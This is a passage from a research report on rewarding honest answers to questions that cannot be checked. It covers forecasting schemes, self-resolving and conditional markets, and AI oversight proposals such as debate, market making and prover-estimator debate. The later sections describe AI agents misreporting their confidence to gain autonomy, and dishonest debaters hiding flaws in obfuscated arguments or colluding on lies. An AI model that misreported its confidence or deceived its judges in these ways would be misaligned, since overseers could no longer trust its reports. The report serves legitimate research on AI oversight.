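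She may also know something the other group does not, for example from an article in a language few people read, and her best response is to ignore it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely, so that someone on the other side will probably find the article too. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. If each has a 1% chance, the chance that they all miss it is 60%. The remedy therefore works much better for information that is merely hard to find than for what a single specialist knows. Lehmann likewise doubts that experts will share private information that the other group's median is unlikely to reflect.

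Karger and colleagues propose discouraging laziness by choosing forecasters who care about their reputation among teammates, requiring visible contributions to the team's discussion, and holding a competition within each team for the best written reasoning, which external judges would rate for logic, creativity and factual accuracy. The competition reintroduces a judge's verdict into the reward, so it helps only as far as the judges can follow the arguments.

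A forecaster may also agree on a number with a friend on the other team. The organiser can watch how people reason, keep the teams anonymous, and use more than two teams, so that a forecaster does not know whose answers will determine her score. Astral Codex Ten leaves open whether this would stop a dedicated cheater, but notes that cheating is possible in theory in any tournament and that most still work.

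### The pull towards what everyone already believes

Even honest, hard-working forecasters with no friends on the other team have an incentive to adjust their answers away from what they believe. The mathematical model that Karger and colleagues offer in support of their method doesn't include this incentive because of one assumption about forecasters' initial beliefs.

In the model, a forecaster spends effort e and receives a signal that is correct on average and has variance 1/e. She then submits a forecast f. If θ is the true value and f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, her utility is

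−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here α measures how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, π is the strength of the reward for agreement, and C(e) is the cost of her effort. Her best forecast is a weighted average:

f = (α × her estimate of θ + π × her estimate of f̄) / (α + π)

Karger and colleagues assume that before a forecaster receives her signal, she considers every possible value of θ equally likely. Her signal is then her best estimate of the truth. If the other forecasters report their signals, their errors average out, so her signal is also her best estimate of f̄, and she reports it whatever the weights. A larger prize also makes her work harder, because her expected loss from an imprecise signal is (α + π)/e.

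But forecasters usually start with some idea, drawn from the same newspapers and historical death tolls. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, analysed people who have both public and private information and want both to be right and to match one another. In equilibrium, these people give the public information more weight than its reliability justifies, because it also helps them predict what others will do.

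This example, with invented numbers that are not from Karger and colleagues, shows how this affects reciprocal scoring. Suppose all forecasters start from a shared estimate of 100. One forecaster's own research points to 200 and is exactly as reliable as the shared estimate, so her honest forecast is 150. She also expects the others' research to point to about 150 on average. But each of them, if honest, will forecast halfway between 100 and the figure his own research suggests, so she expects their average forecast to be about 125.

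If she cares equally about truth and agreement, she will therefore report less than 150. The others have the same reason to stay close to 100, which further lowers her estimate of their average. In equilibrium, everyone reports a number a third of the way from 100 to their own signal. She expects the others to average about 117, so she reports about 133, halfway between 117 and her honest 150.

If she cares only about agreement, nothing stops the slide. She would report 125 if the others were honest, 112.5 if they reasoned as she just did, and so on down to 100, at which point nobody's research affects anybody's forecast. (Strictly, any number on which everyone settles is then an equilibrium. The formula approaches 100 as the weight on truth shrinks to zero.)

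The table shows her equilibrium report for different weights, and for research that is nine times as precise as the shared estimate.

| Weight on agreement | Research as precise as the shared estimate | Research nine times as precise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (honest forecast) | 150 | 190 |
| 50% | 133 | 182 |
| 90% | 109 | 147 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

Good research weakens the pull, which favours recruiting skilled people and giving them time. In the model of Karger and colleagues, a larger prize simply improves the forecasts. When forecasters have a shared starting point, a larger prize also raises the weight on agreement, and a forecaster who cares only about agreement has no reason to do research that will not change her answer.

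Using a group's median instead of a single peer's answer does not solve this. Lehmann suggests that a combined forecast can reward honesty if respondents consider it a better estimate of the truth than their own belief. But a forecaster needs a target that she expects to equal her belief, and greater accuracy does not guarantee that. In the example, the average of many honest forecasts has half the expected squared error of a single forecast, yet our forecaster expects that average to be 125 when she believes 150.

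### Paying for the distance to the last forecast

The average in the example is too close to 100 because every forecaster counts the shared estimate once, and averaging their forecasts does not reduce its weight. A single person who knew all their signals would count it only once. Our forecaster would expect someone who knew nine people's signals to say 145, and someone who knew 99 people's signals to say 149.5.

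Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, create such a person by asking people in sequence. They consider questions with a yes-or-no answer. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and each submit one probability. After every forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability. The last few traders, k of them, receive a flat fee. Every other trader's pay depends on how far she moved the market towards the final forecast. If the forecast before hers was q′, hers was q and the final one is r, she receives

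r ln(q / q′) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q′))

Suppose a forecaster raises the probability from 50% to 70%. She earns 0.17 if the market ends at 80% and loses 0.17 if it ends at 40%. Someone who repeats the previous forecast gets zero. The operator can also run the scheme as a market in shares, where a "yes" share pays 80 cents if the final forecast is 80%, rather than a dollar or nothing.

Because the market ends at random, no trader knows whether she is among the last k, who get a flat fee. If those traders knew, they would have no reason to be careful, and everyone before them would be predicting careless answers. To score about T traders, Srinivasan and colleagues suggest ending the market with probability 1/(T + k) after each forecast. An operator with k people she trusts could instead have them forecast last.

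### Why the last forecast has to come much later

If a trader is honest and the last trader believes her, she expects the final forecast to equal her own belief on average, because a Bayesian cannot expect better information to move her belief in a particular direction. But she can also influence the final forecast, so this alone does not make honesty her best choice.

Srinivasan and colleagues give an example with two traders and a starting probability of 50%. The first trader's signal will lead her to believe either 49% or 99%, and the second trader has almost no information of his own. Suppose the first trader believes 49%, and the operator simply scores her forecast against his. If she reports 49%, she scores about −0.69. If she claims 99%, he believes her and also says about 99%, and she scores about −0.06. The scoring rule gives a higher score for agreement near certainty than for agreement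 near 50%, so she gains by misleading him.

Hiding her forecast from the person who sets her score would prevent this, for instance by running two separate markets and scoring each against the other. But this would again pull forecasts towards the shared prior. Srinivasan and colleagues prefer one market, because two would each collect only half the information.

Both problems shrink as the final trader gains more independent information that the earlier trader lacks. If k later traders each contribute a signal, the difference between a trader's belief and the final forecast she expects is at most

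¼ × [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)] × (1 − δ)ᵏ

Here η is the lowest probability any signal can have, and δ measures how informative the least informative trader's signal is, from 0 (useless) to 1 (conclusive). Once k is large enough, no lie that others would believe earns a trader more than the truth. Honest reporting is then a strict equilibrium, provided that traders believe the forecasts they see.

The number of later buyers needed can be large when signals are weak. In the product example from the previous section, where a good product satisfies 90% of buyers and a bad one 60%, η is 0.1 and δ is about 0.065. The formula gives 81 later buyers to keep the difference below one percentage point, although this is a worst-case bound and fewer might be enough. If the signals were half as informative, the number would roughly double.

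### What the proof assumes

Srinivasan and colleagues state five assumptions, of which the first four are standard for ordinary prediction markets.

- Traders are risk-neutral and reason perfectly by Bayes' rule, and everyone knows this.
- They share a common prior, which covers both the answer and how likely each trader is to receive each signal, and everyone knows this too.
- Different signals always lead to different beliefs, so that later traders can work out a signal from a forecast.
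- Given the true answer, the signals are independent of one another.
- Every trader's signal carries at least a minimum of information, and no possible signal is rarer than some fixed limit, so none is overwhelmingly strong.

The theorem also relies on each trader taking part only once and on a large enough supply of traders.

The last forecast is a good substitute for the truth when traders have independent information. If 81 later traders have all read the same mistaken study, they add little more than one reader of it would. A trader who spots the mistake can lower the probability, but her forecast doesn't include her reasons, so later traders may raise it again. If they do, she would have earned more by leaving the mistake alone.

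The common prior matters even more here than in peer prediction, because the last trader has to interpret everyone else's forecasts. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), a research agenda that sees promise in the design, describes what could happen if the traders come from two populations with different priors. A last trader from the first population may find the second population's forecasts inconsistent with anything he thinks they could have observed, ignore them, and settle the market on his own population's view. It also raises concerns about how much power the last trader has and about letting anyone join. In an open market, one person with several accounts could fill many of the last k places and add only one person's information. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several final forecasts, which would at least limit the damage from a single careless trader.

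The model also assumes that traders already have their signals. There is some reward for research, since a trader with new information expects to earn more than one who copies the last forecast, but this reward falls as the market becomes more certain. With a distant final forecast, the first buyer in the product example would expect to earn about 0.063 for her honest answer, while a buyer who arrives when the market stands at 95% would expect about 0.014. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the effort of getting signals to future work, because it could make the signals depend on one another.

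### Whether the market has a fundamental value

In a simpler design by the philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, people trade freely until a random moment, and the closing price determines what the shares are worth. Unlike shares in a company, these shares have no profits behind them, and Lehmann calls such a market "a bubble without a fundamental value". Ahlstrom-Vij argues that honesty may still be the natural convention, since traders have no other obvious strategy. Lehmann sees no other reason to expect such markets to work, but an experiment in Ahlstrom-Vij's *Self-resolving Information Markets* found them about as accurate as ordinary markets.

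Srinivasan and colleagues' design also pays traders only according to later forecasts, but their theorem answers part of the objection. When traders expect one another to be honest, each expects the last forecast to equal her own belief about the real question. The truth then serves as the fundamental value, and nobody gains by trading on anything else. Ahlstrom-Vij relies on a convention instead and has no proof that a trader would want to follow it.

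The theorem does not show that traders will expect honesty. If they all expect the market to end at 90% whatever anyone knows, each does best by forecasting 90%. Srinivasan and colleagues make such equilibria less attractive, because everyone after the first scored trader earns zero for repeating the same number. This improves on the 2005 peer-prediction method, under which buyers could earn more by all saying "yes" than by being honest. But the first trader still earns something for moving the market to the agreed number. If she moves it from 50% almost to certainty, she collects nearly 0.69, the most the market can pay out apart from flat fees. A group that agreed on this beforehand could share the money without doing any research.

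Scoring every trader against the same final forecast also prevents one form of collusion. Srinivasan and colleagues consider an alternative that pays traders sooner by scoring each forecast against the one a fixed number of places later. If that number is even, traders can collude by alternating between forecasts of 0% and 100%. Each trader then moves the previous forecast as far as possible and exactly matches the forecast she is scored against, which makes her payment infinite.

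When a question will eventually be answered, a chain of markets can provide the missing fundamental value. Astral Codex Ten describes one for the question of whether America's economy will be larger than China's in 2100. Traders today bet on what the price will be in a market five years from now, traders in that market bet on the price in the next one, and the market that opens in 2095 settles on the real figures. Nobody has to tie up money for decades, but every price still depends, through the prices in later markets, on an outcome that someone will observe. A chain cannot do this for the effect of a mask mandate that nobody adopted, because nobody will ever observe that effect.

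## Conditional markets and questions checked only sometimes

Before a government decides whether to mandate masks, people can bet in a conditional market on how many deaths would occur under each policy. After the government chooses, officials can count the deaths under that policy, and the count is used to settle the bets on it.

### How a conditional bet works

Suppose a trader pays 40 cents for a contract that takes effect only if the government introduces a mask mandate. If there is a mandate, the contract pays $1 if the pandemic kills more than 300,000 people and nothing otherwise. If there is no mandate, she gets her 40 cents back. She therefore has to consider only what would happen with a mandate, and the contract is worth buying if she thinks the chance of more than 300,000 deaths in that case is above 40%.

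In his 2002 slides *Conditional Markets*, Hanson gets the same kind of probability from ordinary contracts. One pays $1 if the United States moves troops and there is a war, and another pays $1 if it moves troops, whether or not there is a war. If the first trades at 6 cents and the second at 20, traders put the chance of war given a troop movement at 6/20, or 30%. A similar pair of contracts gives the chance of war if the troops stay put, and the government can compare the two chances.

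Hanson had proposed in 1999 that such comparisons could advise decision-makers. A company's board could run one market on the share price if it dismisses the chief executive and another on the price if it keeps him. Hanson later gave the name futarchy to a form of government that chooses between policies using market forecasts of an agreed measure of welfare.

Only one of the two markets settles on an outcome. The other refunds its bets, so its traders lose nothing if they were wrong, even though their price influenced the decision.

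### A mandate that seems to kill

Astral Codex Ten reports that Karger and colleagues argued against conditional markets using the example of mask mandates, which governments are more likely to impose when a pandemic is bad. Suppose a pandemic is equally likely to be severe, with 500,000 deaths, or mild, with 100,000, and a mandate always cuts deaths by 10%. The government imposes a mandate in 80% of severe pandemics and 20% of mild ones.

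Four out of five mandates then come during a severe pandemic. Traders in the mandate market expect 0.8 × 450,000 + 0.2 × 90,000 = 378,000 deaths. Traders in the other market expect 0.2 × 500,000 + 0.8 × 100,000 = 180,000. Both prices are correct forecasts for their own bets, but comparing them makes the mandate appear to more than double the death toll. The government instead needs to compare the 270,000 deaths expected if it introduces a mandate whatever the severity with the 300,000 expected if it never does.

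Statisticians write P(A|B) for the probability of A when we observe B, and P(A|do(B)) for the probability of A when we bring B about. Dynomight argues in the 2025 essay *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that conditional markets give the first probability, but decisions need the second. In one example, traders think that replacing Elon Musk would slightly help Tesla, but have also heard a rumour that the chair of the board wants to ruin him. If she fires him, the rumour is probably true and she may harm the company in other ways, so the share price conditional on his dismissal is low.

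### Lying to get scored

A forecaster may also have a reason to lie even if the decision-maker relies only on the market. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, imagine a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If she says so, the manager hires B, the market on A refunds its bets, and she earns nothing for her correction. If she reports 70% for A but claims that B's chance is only 65%, the manager hires A, she collects her reward, and her lie about B is never tested because B isn't hired.

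Chen and colleagues remove this temptation by having the manager choose at random, giving each developer some chance of being hired. He then divides every score by the probability of the choice he made. Suppose he pays $1,000 for each point by which a forecast improves the quadratic score. Before the division, raising A's probability from 60% to 70% would earn the expert $70 if A finishes on time and cost her $130 if A is late. The table shows what happens when A is unlikely to be hired.

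| Chance of hiring A | A hired, on time | A hired, late | Expert's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $70 | −$130 | $10 |
| 5% | $1,400 | −$2,600 | $10 |
| 0.1% | $70,000 | −$130,000 | $10 |

In the middle row, for example, she expects 0.05 × (0.7 × $1,400 − 0.3 × $2,600) = $10. Since she expects $10 whatever A's chances of getting the job, she has no reason to influence the decision. Lowering B's forecast to 65% would now cost her $22.50 on average. But in the bottom row, she gets nothing for her forecast of A 999 times out of 1,000, and wins or loses a very large sum the other time. The scheme relies on risk-neutral experts who can pay when they lose.

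The same scaling corrects the mask prices if the government decides by lottery and publishes the odds. Bets on the mandate would count 1/0.8 = 1.25 times in a severe pandemic and 1/0.2 = 5 times in a mild one. A severe pandemic with a mandate has a 40% chance and a mild one with a mandate has a 10% chance, so after scaling the two count equally and traders expect 270,000 deaths. This correction doesn't work if a cabinet decides by debate, because there are then no published odds to scale by.

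Chen and colleagues proved that no way of scoring can make honesty strictly best in such a market unless every option has some chance of being chosen. If the manager will certainly not hire A, two experts who disagree only about A expect the same payment from any given report, so no payment can get each of them to report her own belief. The manager must therefore sometimes hire the developer he thinks is worse. He can make this rarer, but his greatest possible loss on payments grows without limit as the smallest chance approaches zero. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that traders do not need to know the chances in advance, as long as they trust that every option has one.

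A decision-maker can avoid the lottery by settling for less information. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that a decision-maker who wants the best expected result can reward a single expert for recommending the best option, and then always take it. For example, an adviser whose pay rises with the number of survivors would recommend the policy she thinks will save the most lives, but she would have no strict incentive to say honestly how many would die under the other policy. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) credits Oesterheld and Conitzer with showing that only the expected value of the recommended option can be elicited truthfully.

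Another way is to have experts report simultaneously, without seeing one another's forecasts. Each expert is then unsure which option will win, and *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that this uncertainty can replace the lottery. The proof assumes a common prior and some technical conditions. It does not cover an open market, where everyone watches the price.

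### The dispute over ordinary conditional prices

Few organisations would choose policies by lottery, so it matters whether ordinary conditional markets are good enough. Hanson accepts that they can mislead and calls the problem decision selection bias. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he says it arises only when someone decides using information that came out after traders set the price. His remedies are to let people with inside information trade and to announce the decision just before making it. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he also suggests letting the market decide directly.

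Dynomight replies that putting the market in charge does not solve the problem. Suppose coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads, while coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. The operator will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund bets on the other. If traders will learn which kind of coin B is before the market closes, a contract on B is almost free of risk, because either B always lands heads and the contract pays $1, or B's price collapses and the buyer gets a refund. When Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, traders priced B far above A, although the prices were right by the time the market closed.

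Dynomight then changed the timing so that the market could close on a wrong price. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes, and an equal chance that the truth about B comes out. Risk-neutral traders would price B at about 74 cents, so if the market closed before the truth came out, the operator would flip the worse coin. That lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here. But if B had only a 45% chance of landing heads, the same calculation would give a price of 62 cents, and the operator would still choose it over A.

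A commenter on Dynomight's essay defends the markets' choice of the best option, though not their other prices. People may overpay for an unlikely option, such as amputating a leg to treat cancer, as long as they expect a refund if it turns out to be a bad idea. If the option looked likely to win, they would sell. The second coin example shows that this defence fails when information may arrive either before or after the market closes. Hanson's answer is to open a new market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option, so that no information can arrive between the price and the choice.

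*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a later essay, argues that the market can create the problem by itself. Suppose someone proposes a giant, half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square, and traders believe the market would approve it only in good times. Each trader has her own rough idea of how the economy is doing. Approval would suggest that the others are optimistic, so welfare conditional on approval looks high, and the market approves a bull that everyone knows is a waste of money.

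The disagreement depends on whether the closing prices already reflect everything the traders know. If they do, approval reveals nothing new and Hanson is right. If information is scattered among traders and the prices reflect it poorly, approval reveals something new, and the essay points out that this is when a market would be most useful. Neither side has shown how common the problem is. Hanson bases his claim that it is rare on diagrams of possible correlations, and the essay's mathematical model assumes that approval is more likely in good times.

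### Randomising a few decisions

Hanson's most reliable remedy is to make a few decisions at random. In one version, the decision-maker rolls two dice and, if both show a one, flips a coin to choose the policy. The relevant bets settle only after a double one. In the mask example, these bets would give the correct 270,000 and 300,000, because the coin flip is unrelated to severity.

Randomising some decisions achieves little unless bets settle only on those decisions. If a coin flip decided whether to impose a mandate in 5% of cases but bets settled on all cases, the expected death tolls would only move to about 373,000 with a mandate and 186,000 without. The essay on the bronze bull makes the same objection to randomising a small fraction of decisions.

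Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that the market would have accepted, because occasionally dropping a good change does less harm than adopting a bad one. A reader asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the random rejections, and the mask example shows that they would. If a market settled only when a lottery had overturned a planned mandate, its price would imply 420,000 deaths, since four out of five planned mandates are for severe pandemics. Comparing this with the 378,000 deaths expected when the mandate goes ahead reveals the 10% reduction.

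Bets that rarely settle are also cheap to manipulate. The bronze bull essay gives the example of two companies competing for a government contract. Bets settle only if the contract is awarded at random, which happens 1% of the time. Otherwise, officials give it to the company with the higher price about 80% of the time. The worse company can push up its own price while risking its money only 0.5% of the time, so it could afford to stake almost 160 times what the contract is worth. An honest trader who bets against it gets a refund 99.5% of the time. Scaling up the payments would restore the manipulator's expected loss and the honest trader's expected profit, but both would then need enough money to cover a rare, enormous loss. An organisation with a thousand questions could ease that requirement by settling only one, chosen at random, so that traders can stake the same money on all of them.

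Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, proposed a fix that doesn't use lotteries in a *Mantic Monday* post of January 2026. A second set of markets would predict what the conditional prices will be just before the decision. If everyone knows by then how severe the pandemic is, the two prices will be either 450,000 and 500,000 or 90,000 and 100,000. Today's traders would therefore predict averages of 270,000 and 300,000. The method fails to the extent that the government still knows something then that traders do not, as Alexander largely acknowledges.

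### Checking a few answers

A lottery over policies makes a few forecasts checkable. When the answers to questions already exist but are hard to obtain, the designer can instead check a few at random. For example, a teaching assistant can regrade some of the essays that students graded for one another.

Suppose a student who reads an essay carefully agrees with the assistant 90% of the time, and one who guesses agrees half the time. Careful reading takes effort the student values at $2. If the assistant regrades one essay in ten, a $50 bonus for agreement just covers that effort, since 0.1 × 0.4 × $50 = $2. If he regrades one in a hundred, the bonus has to be $500. As in the decision market, the payment must increase as checks become rarer.

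In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) studied how to reward graders when only some essays are regraded. They showed that paying a flat reward for the unchecked essays gives stronger incentive guarantees than using any of a large set of peer-prediction mechanisms for them, and needs fewer checks.

The advantage of the flat reward is that a student's pay does not depend on what other students do, so students cannot gain by coordinating. Under peer prediction they can, as did the buyers who based their answers on the first letter of a product's name. Spot checks would then have to outweigh that gain as well as the effort of answering honestly.

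The trusted evaluations in Gao and colleagues' setting can be noisy but must be unbiased. If the assistants all overlook the same kind of mistake, students do best to overlook it too. The students must also be unable to tell which essays might be regraded. This second condition fails for a forecaster who answers a hundred questions about next year and one about the next century, because she knows nobody will check the last one in time and can put no effort into it.

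Both devices work only if some of the truth is eventually revealed. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that decision markets still pay out on some eventual outcome. If the government has already declined to introduce a mandate, the chance of observing its outcome is zero, and no payment is large enough to make up for that. Randomising future mandates would reveal their average effect, but not what a mandate would have done in 2020.

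### Proposals for training AI predictors

Forecasts by AI systems can also influence what they predict. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, another part of its research agenda, includes the open problem of what to reward when reporting a probability changes it. It cites a 2017 proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke that resembles Hanson's use of dice. The developer hides a few of the system's answers at random and scores only those. Since nobody has read the hidden answers, they cannot have changed the outcome, but scoring them still requires an outcome that someone can observe.

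*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* studies a related conflict in AI agents whose stated confidence determines how much they are allowed to do without approval. Even if a proper scoring rule scores every statement against the outcome, an agent that also benefits from being allowed to act has a reason to misreport its confidence.

Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal, AI safety via market making, borrows from markets in a different way. One model predicts what a human will believe about a question after reading a series of arguments. A second model is rewarded for finding arguments that change this prediction. The first model is scored against the human's final belief. If training succeeds, the prediction already accounts for every argument the second model can find, so no further argument changes it. The scheme has no refunds or random checks, and it uses the human's verdict in place of the truth.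 A wrong but persuasive argument will therefore distort the prediction unless the second model finds a rebuttal that the human accepts.

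## What has been proved about honest play in debate

Hubinger's market making trains one model to find the arguments that will change a human's mind. Debate, an older proposal, has two models argue against each other and rewards the one that the human judge believes at the end. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei hoped that telling the truth would be the best way to win, even on questions far too hard for the judge.

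### The game and its reward

Two models see the same question, and each states an answer of its choice, which may match the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training makes each model more likely to win. After training, a model can answer questions without a debate.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, two models debate where the judge should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first model points out that his passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The exchange follows a single line of argument, so it never covers the beaches or the weather, and a model that switches to Hawaii halfway through loses. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go cannot tell which move is best, but can count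 the score after two strong players have finished.

In debate, one model's gain is always the other's loss, so the two cannot both profit from agreeing on a falsehood, unlike the buyers who could all earn more by saying "yes". Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both models when they seem honest, but objected that the two could then collude on lies that sound consistent. Their proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an open empirical question.

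### Ten rounds to check 1,024 numbers

Suppose 1,024 numbers add up to 50,000, and the judge has time to look at only one. Alice says the total is 50,007, and Bob says she is wrong. Alice must then give totals for the two halves of the list that add up to 50,007. She correctly gives 24,000 for the first half, so she has to claim 26,007 for the second, which really adds up to 26,000. Bob has added up the numbers himself, so he disputes the second half. Alice splits it into two parts of 256 numbers, and they continue in the same way. After ten rounds, only one number is in dispute. Alice says the 700th number is 19, but the judge looks and sees that it is 12.

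The judge does ten additions and reads one number. Alice could have put the extra 7 anywhere or spread it over many numbers, but whenever a total is wrong, at least one of its halves is wrong too. If her first figure had been right, she could have given correct figures at every step, and Bob would have lost whichever half he disputed.

The result depends on the judge's final look at the list. If the list were locked away, or if the judge misread the 12 as a 19, Alice would win. Irving and colleagues note that it is useless to debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. Debate therefore needs a judge who is right about some small final step. Peer prediction doesn't need such a judge, because nobody has to test a product, but it does need assumptions about how people's signals are related. In a debate about the mask mandate, the judge could check a laboratory result on how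 well masks filter the virus, but not how people would have behaved under a mandate that never existed.

### What a limited judge can decide

Complexity theory classifies questions by how fast the work of answering them grows as the questions get longer. The judge in Irving and colleagues' theorem is limited to polynomial time, which means its work can grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. By contrast, work that doubles with every extra symbol in the question soon exceeds what any computer can do.

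On his own, such a judge can answer only questions that are easy to solve. With one adviser, he can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as a large sudoku. Irving and colleagues proved that if two opposing advisers play perfectly and make a polynomial number of statements, the judge can decide every question in a class called PSPACE. These are the questions a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it took exponentially long.

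One such question is how many primes there are below a certain 100-digit number. Nobody could test all the candidates, but Alice can state a count for each half of the range and Bob can dispute one of the counts, as they did with the sum. After about 333 halvings, a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

The judge can also decide after reading very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) have Alice write out a whole calculation and Bob point to one faulty step. For a calculation with about a million elementary logical steps, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 to see where Bob is pointing and three to check that step. They proved that for any question debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

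These theorems assume debaters who can compute anything. In the prime-counting example, Bob must know which of Alice's two counts is wrong, and in general he has to count the primes to find out. Irving and colleagues offer their result as an analogy and do not expect real models to reach all of PSPACE.

### Limiting the honest side's effort

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, looked for a game in which an honest debater with limited computing power can beat a liar with unlimited computing power. In their simplest version, Alice again writes out her whole argument and Bob points to a step he considers wrong. The honest side's work grows only slightly faster than the length of the argument, while the number of human judgements stays constant. If a model drafts a contract, for example, the human reads the same small number of sentences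 whether the contract has ten pages or a thousand.

People do not always give the same verdict on the same question, so a second version has Alice state how likely a human is to agree with each step. Suppose she is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study, saying that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge polls human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. The side that is right wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate raises that figure.

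This version needs an extra condition, because tiny errors in the stated probabilities could add up over a long argument. Shifting all the human judgements by up to one percentage point must change the probability of the final answer by less than K percentage points. The number of ratings required grows with the square of K. Even when K is 1, the published protocol would need about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, although constants in such proofs are usually much larger than necessary.

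The main limitation is that Alice must write out an argument that a human could have checked in full, given enough time. For a large piece of software, she would have to explain why every line works. In the original game, she could give a summary and explain only the parts that Bob disputed.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Explaining only the disputed parts depends on Bob being able to tell which part to dispute. Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. Both debaters can quickly test that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible factors, from 2 up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of the ten claims is false. If Bob could identify the false claim in every round, he could factor the number, which much of today's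 encryption assumes is infeasible. If he guesses, he has a one in ten chance of being right in each round, and it takes about 300 rounds to narrow the range to a single number.

This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020. A dishonest debater splits a false claim into many plausible steps, and both sides know that one step is wrong but neither can find it. The judge cannot take Bob's word that there is a flaw, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long argument that is correct. For this number, Bob could explain the fast test instead, but for many questions he will have no shortcut that the judge can follow. Obfuscated arguments also turned up in early trials with human debaters.

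### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) has Alice, the prover, break the claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and only says how likely each part is to be true.

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward that is larger on average when Bob thinks her answer likely.
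2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another. Together these imply a new probability for the original claim. If Bob's old and new figures differ in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference on average, and Bob loses it. If she named the wrong direction, she pays him.
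4. Alice chooses a sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it, with higher stakes each round.
5. In the last round, the judge's verdict on a small claim takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Bob can now say that the number is certainly not prime, that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, and that each range is equally likely to contain it. These figures are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them. She then has to pick a range and say whether Bob's 90% for "no factor here" is too high or too low. If she says it is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages zero. To gain on average, she would have to know where the factor is.

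The general proof shows that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob whose probabilities she cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth. This Bob needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that grows very fast with the number of sub-claims per round. With ten sub-claims, one term in that factor exceeds a billion. Against this Bob, Alice's expected reward is at most proportional to how often her first answer is right, plus a small error. An honest Alice can secure the full amount if she knows the answer to every sub-claim and her argument is stable.

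### Stable and fragile arguments

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. More precisely, it has stability ρ if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε.

Suppose 60 of the 90 studies of a drug found it effective, and Alice claims that most did. To overturn her majority, Bob has to cast doubt on at least 15 of those 60. If he spreads the doubt evenly, he must say that each has a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. Alice can then pick any of the 60 and show that his estimate is off by 25 points.

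Now suppose that only 50 out of 99 studies support the drug. A dishonest Bob can claim that exactly one of the 50 is flawed and that he doesn't know which. This overturns the majority, yet he gives each study only a 2% chance of being flawed, so Alice can gain very little by correcting him and may lose even though she is right. Bob must be allowed to answer this way because an honest Bob uses the same kind of answer to defeat an obfuscated argument.

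The condition therefore excludes correct arguments that depend on every part being true. A proof with 1,000 essential steps has a ρ of 1,000 if Alice presents each step as a separate sub-claim. The question from the start of the report, whether the ninth step of a proof is valid, may well need such an argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical sub-claims to proof-checking software and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. Failures of stability make the method less useful but do not help a dishonest Alice.

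Many ordinary arguments have at least one fragile point. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, another part of its research agenda, gives the example of a debater who spells out what a question means and then presents plenty of evidence, all of which is irrelevant if she has misread the question.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so it allows errors on particular ones. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him using the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain, so training has to find him in some other way.

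The first version of the theorem, from 2025, defined stability in a way that left an error in the main proof. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it in the July 2026 version.

### Choosing the disputed part at random

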